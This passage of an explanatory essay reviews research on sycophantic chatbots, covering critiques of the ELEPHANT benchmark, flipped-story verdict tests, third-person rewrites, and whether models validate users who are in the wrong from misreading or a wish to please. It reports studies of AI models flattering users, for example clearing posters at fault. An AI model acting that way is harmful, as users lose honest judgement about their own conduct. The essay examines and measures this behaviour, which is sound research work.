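SESI also took its answers from Reddit, and the same doubt applies here. In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter from Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University. Meng agreed that flattery is a predictable result of training on users' preferences but questioned the comparison with people. In passages quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argued that popular comments may not reflect how people talk to someone they know, and that people flatter one another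 too. Meng also warned that reducing flattery might make chatbots seem less empathetic and less useful.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accepted that no single human baseline is right, because people use one chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because many users see AI as neutral, and judgements from paid online workers led to the same conclusion. They wrote that it is an open question whether close friends would differ from models more or less than strangers do. Their answer is fair for someone who wants an impartial opinion, but less so for someone who wants support from a friend.

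Another objection is that *ELEPHANT* may penalise tact. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) point out that validation and hedging are also signs of conversational receptiveness, which means showing that one has considered another person's view while being free to disagree. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite human comments that told posters they were in the wrong. The rewrites were much more receptive and kept the verdict 97.9% of the time, but they scored clearly higher on a sycophancy total that combined *ELEPHANT*'s first three measures with a measure of positivity.

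Isley and colleagues then showed 200 people original replies next to receptive versions. Participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to those versions. Participants who believed the poster was in the wrong showed the same pattern. Receptive versions of model-written replies gained only 0.13 points, perhaps because the originals were already tactful.

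People's preference for tact doesn't show that it is good for them, since participants in the *Science* study also preferred harmful flattery. But here the verdict stayed the same, so participants were not simply rewarding agreement. Validation and indirectness scores therefore can't distinguish a tactful critic from a flatterer. *ELEPHANT* found that politeness correlated only weakly with its measures in human replies, but receptiveness is broader than politeness.

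GPT-4o's labels are another source of doubt. In *ELEPHANT*, they matched the majority of three trained annotators on 83% to 88% of examples. But when Klem and Peters had two people check 100 replies to posters in the wrong, GPT-4o agreed with each of them on only 59% to 70%, depending on the measure. It judged that 53% of the replies accepted the poster's framing, while the two people said 31% and 36%. So the true gap between models and people may be smaller than measured, unless GPT-4o overcounts equally in human replies. The flipped-story verdicts avoid both problems because they need no judge and leave no room for tact.

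### Misreading the conflict or pleasing the user

A model might clear someone who is in the wrong because it can't tell who was at fault, or because it can tell and prefers to please. GPT-5 offers some evidence of the second. It gave the right pair of verdicts in 73% of the flipped pairs. In its free replies to the same pairs, it accepted both tellers' framing 81% of the time. These two groups must overlap:

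73 + 81 − 100 = 54%

In at least 54% of the pairs, then, GPT-5 correctly identified who was at fault when it had to choose, but challenged neither person's account when it could write freely. The real figure may be lower if GPT-4o overcounted the replies that accepted a person's account. A reply can also accept someone's account without approving of their conduct, so some of these replies may have been tactful criticism.

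If models misjudge conflicts mainly because they favor the user, they should judge better when the story is about somebody else. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that "I" became "someone" or "he". Replies to posters in the wrong became less validating and more direct, which suggests that models soften their tone for the user. But the verdicts did not improve. Models cleared both sides in 54% of pairs, up from 48%, and even GPT-5's share rose from 22% to 36%.

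This is evidence against a desire to please the user being the whole explanation, but the test had flaws. Models often still addressed their answers to "you", as if the person in the story had written to them. The rewritten story also kept one person's selection of facts. A model may side with the teller because it treats the account as accurate, which is neither flattery nor a fixed pattern. A better comparison would give the model both accounts, ask who was at fault, and then have it advise each person separately.

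van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, also changed the point of view. They gave four models 2,939 posts from the same forum, in the original form and in 11 altered versions. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered the verdict 7.5% of the time, which is little more than the models vary when they judge the same post again. Retelling the story from a neutral first-person or third-person viewpoint altered it 24.3% of the time. On the definition of understanding used here, that is a failure, since the conflict itself had not changed. However, the retellings also removed the forum's usual wording, and most changes came in cases that were unclear to begin with.

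In the same experiment, the models often blamed the poster more when a sentence was added in which the poster denied having done anything wrong. Flattery can't easily explain this, because a flattering model should have accepted the denial. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, speaking to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, took this fragility to mean that the *Science* study shows only the minimum level of flattery. But if a user's self-defence can also make a model harsher, fragile judgements don't all favour the user.

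When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to be validating only when appropriate, it validated about 99% of the posters who were in the wrong, up from 83% without that instruction. When they told it to challenge the user's premise only where appropriate, it challenged nearly everyone, including people asking for ordinary advice. GPT-4o could both validate and challenge, but it applied whichever behavior the instruction mentioned to almost every case. This fits a fixed pattern better than a deliberate effort to please.

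Isley and colleagues found that newer models behaved more selectively, but telling them to be more receptive could also make them defer more to the user. When the researchers first anchored a model to its independent judgement, it became much more receptive without deferring more. So these models had formed a judgement that a request for tact could otherwise override, as the second explanation predicts. However, anchoring can't correct that judgement if the model has misread the conflict.
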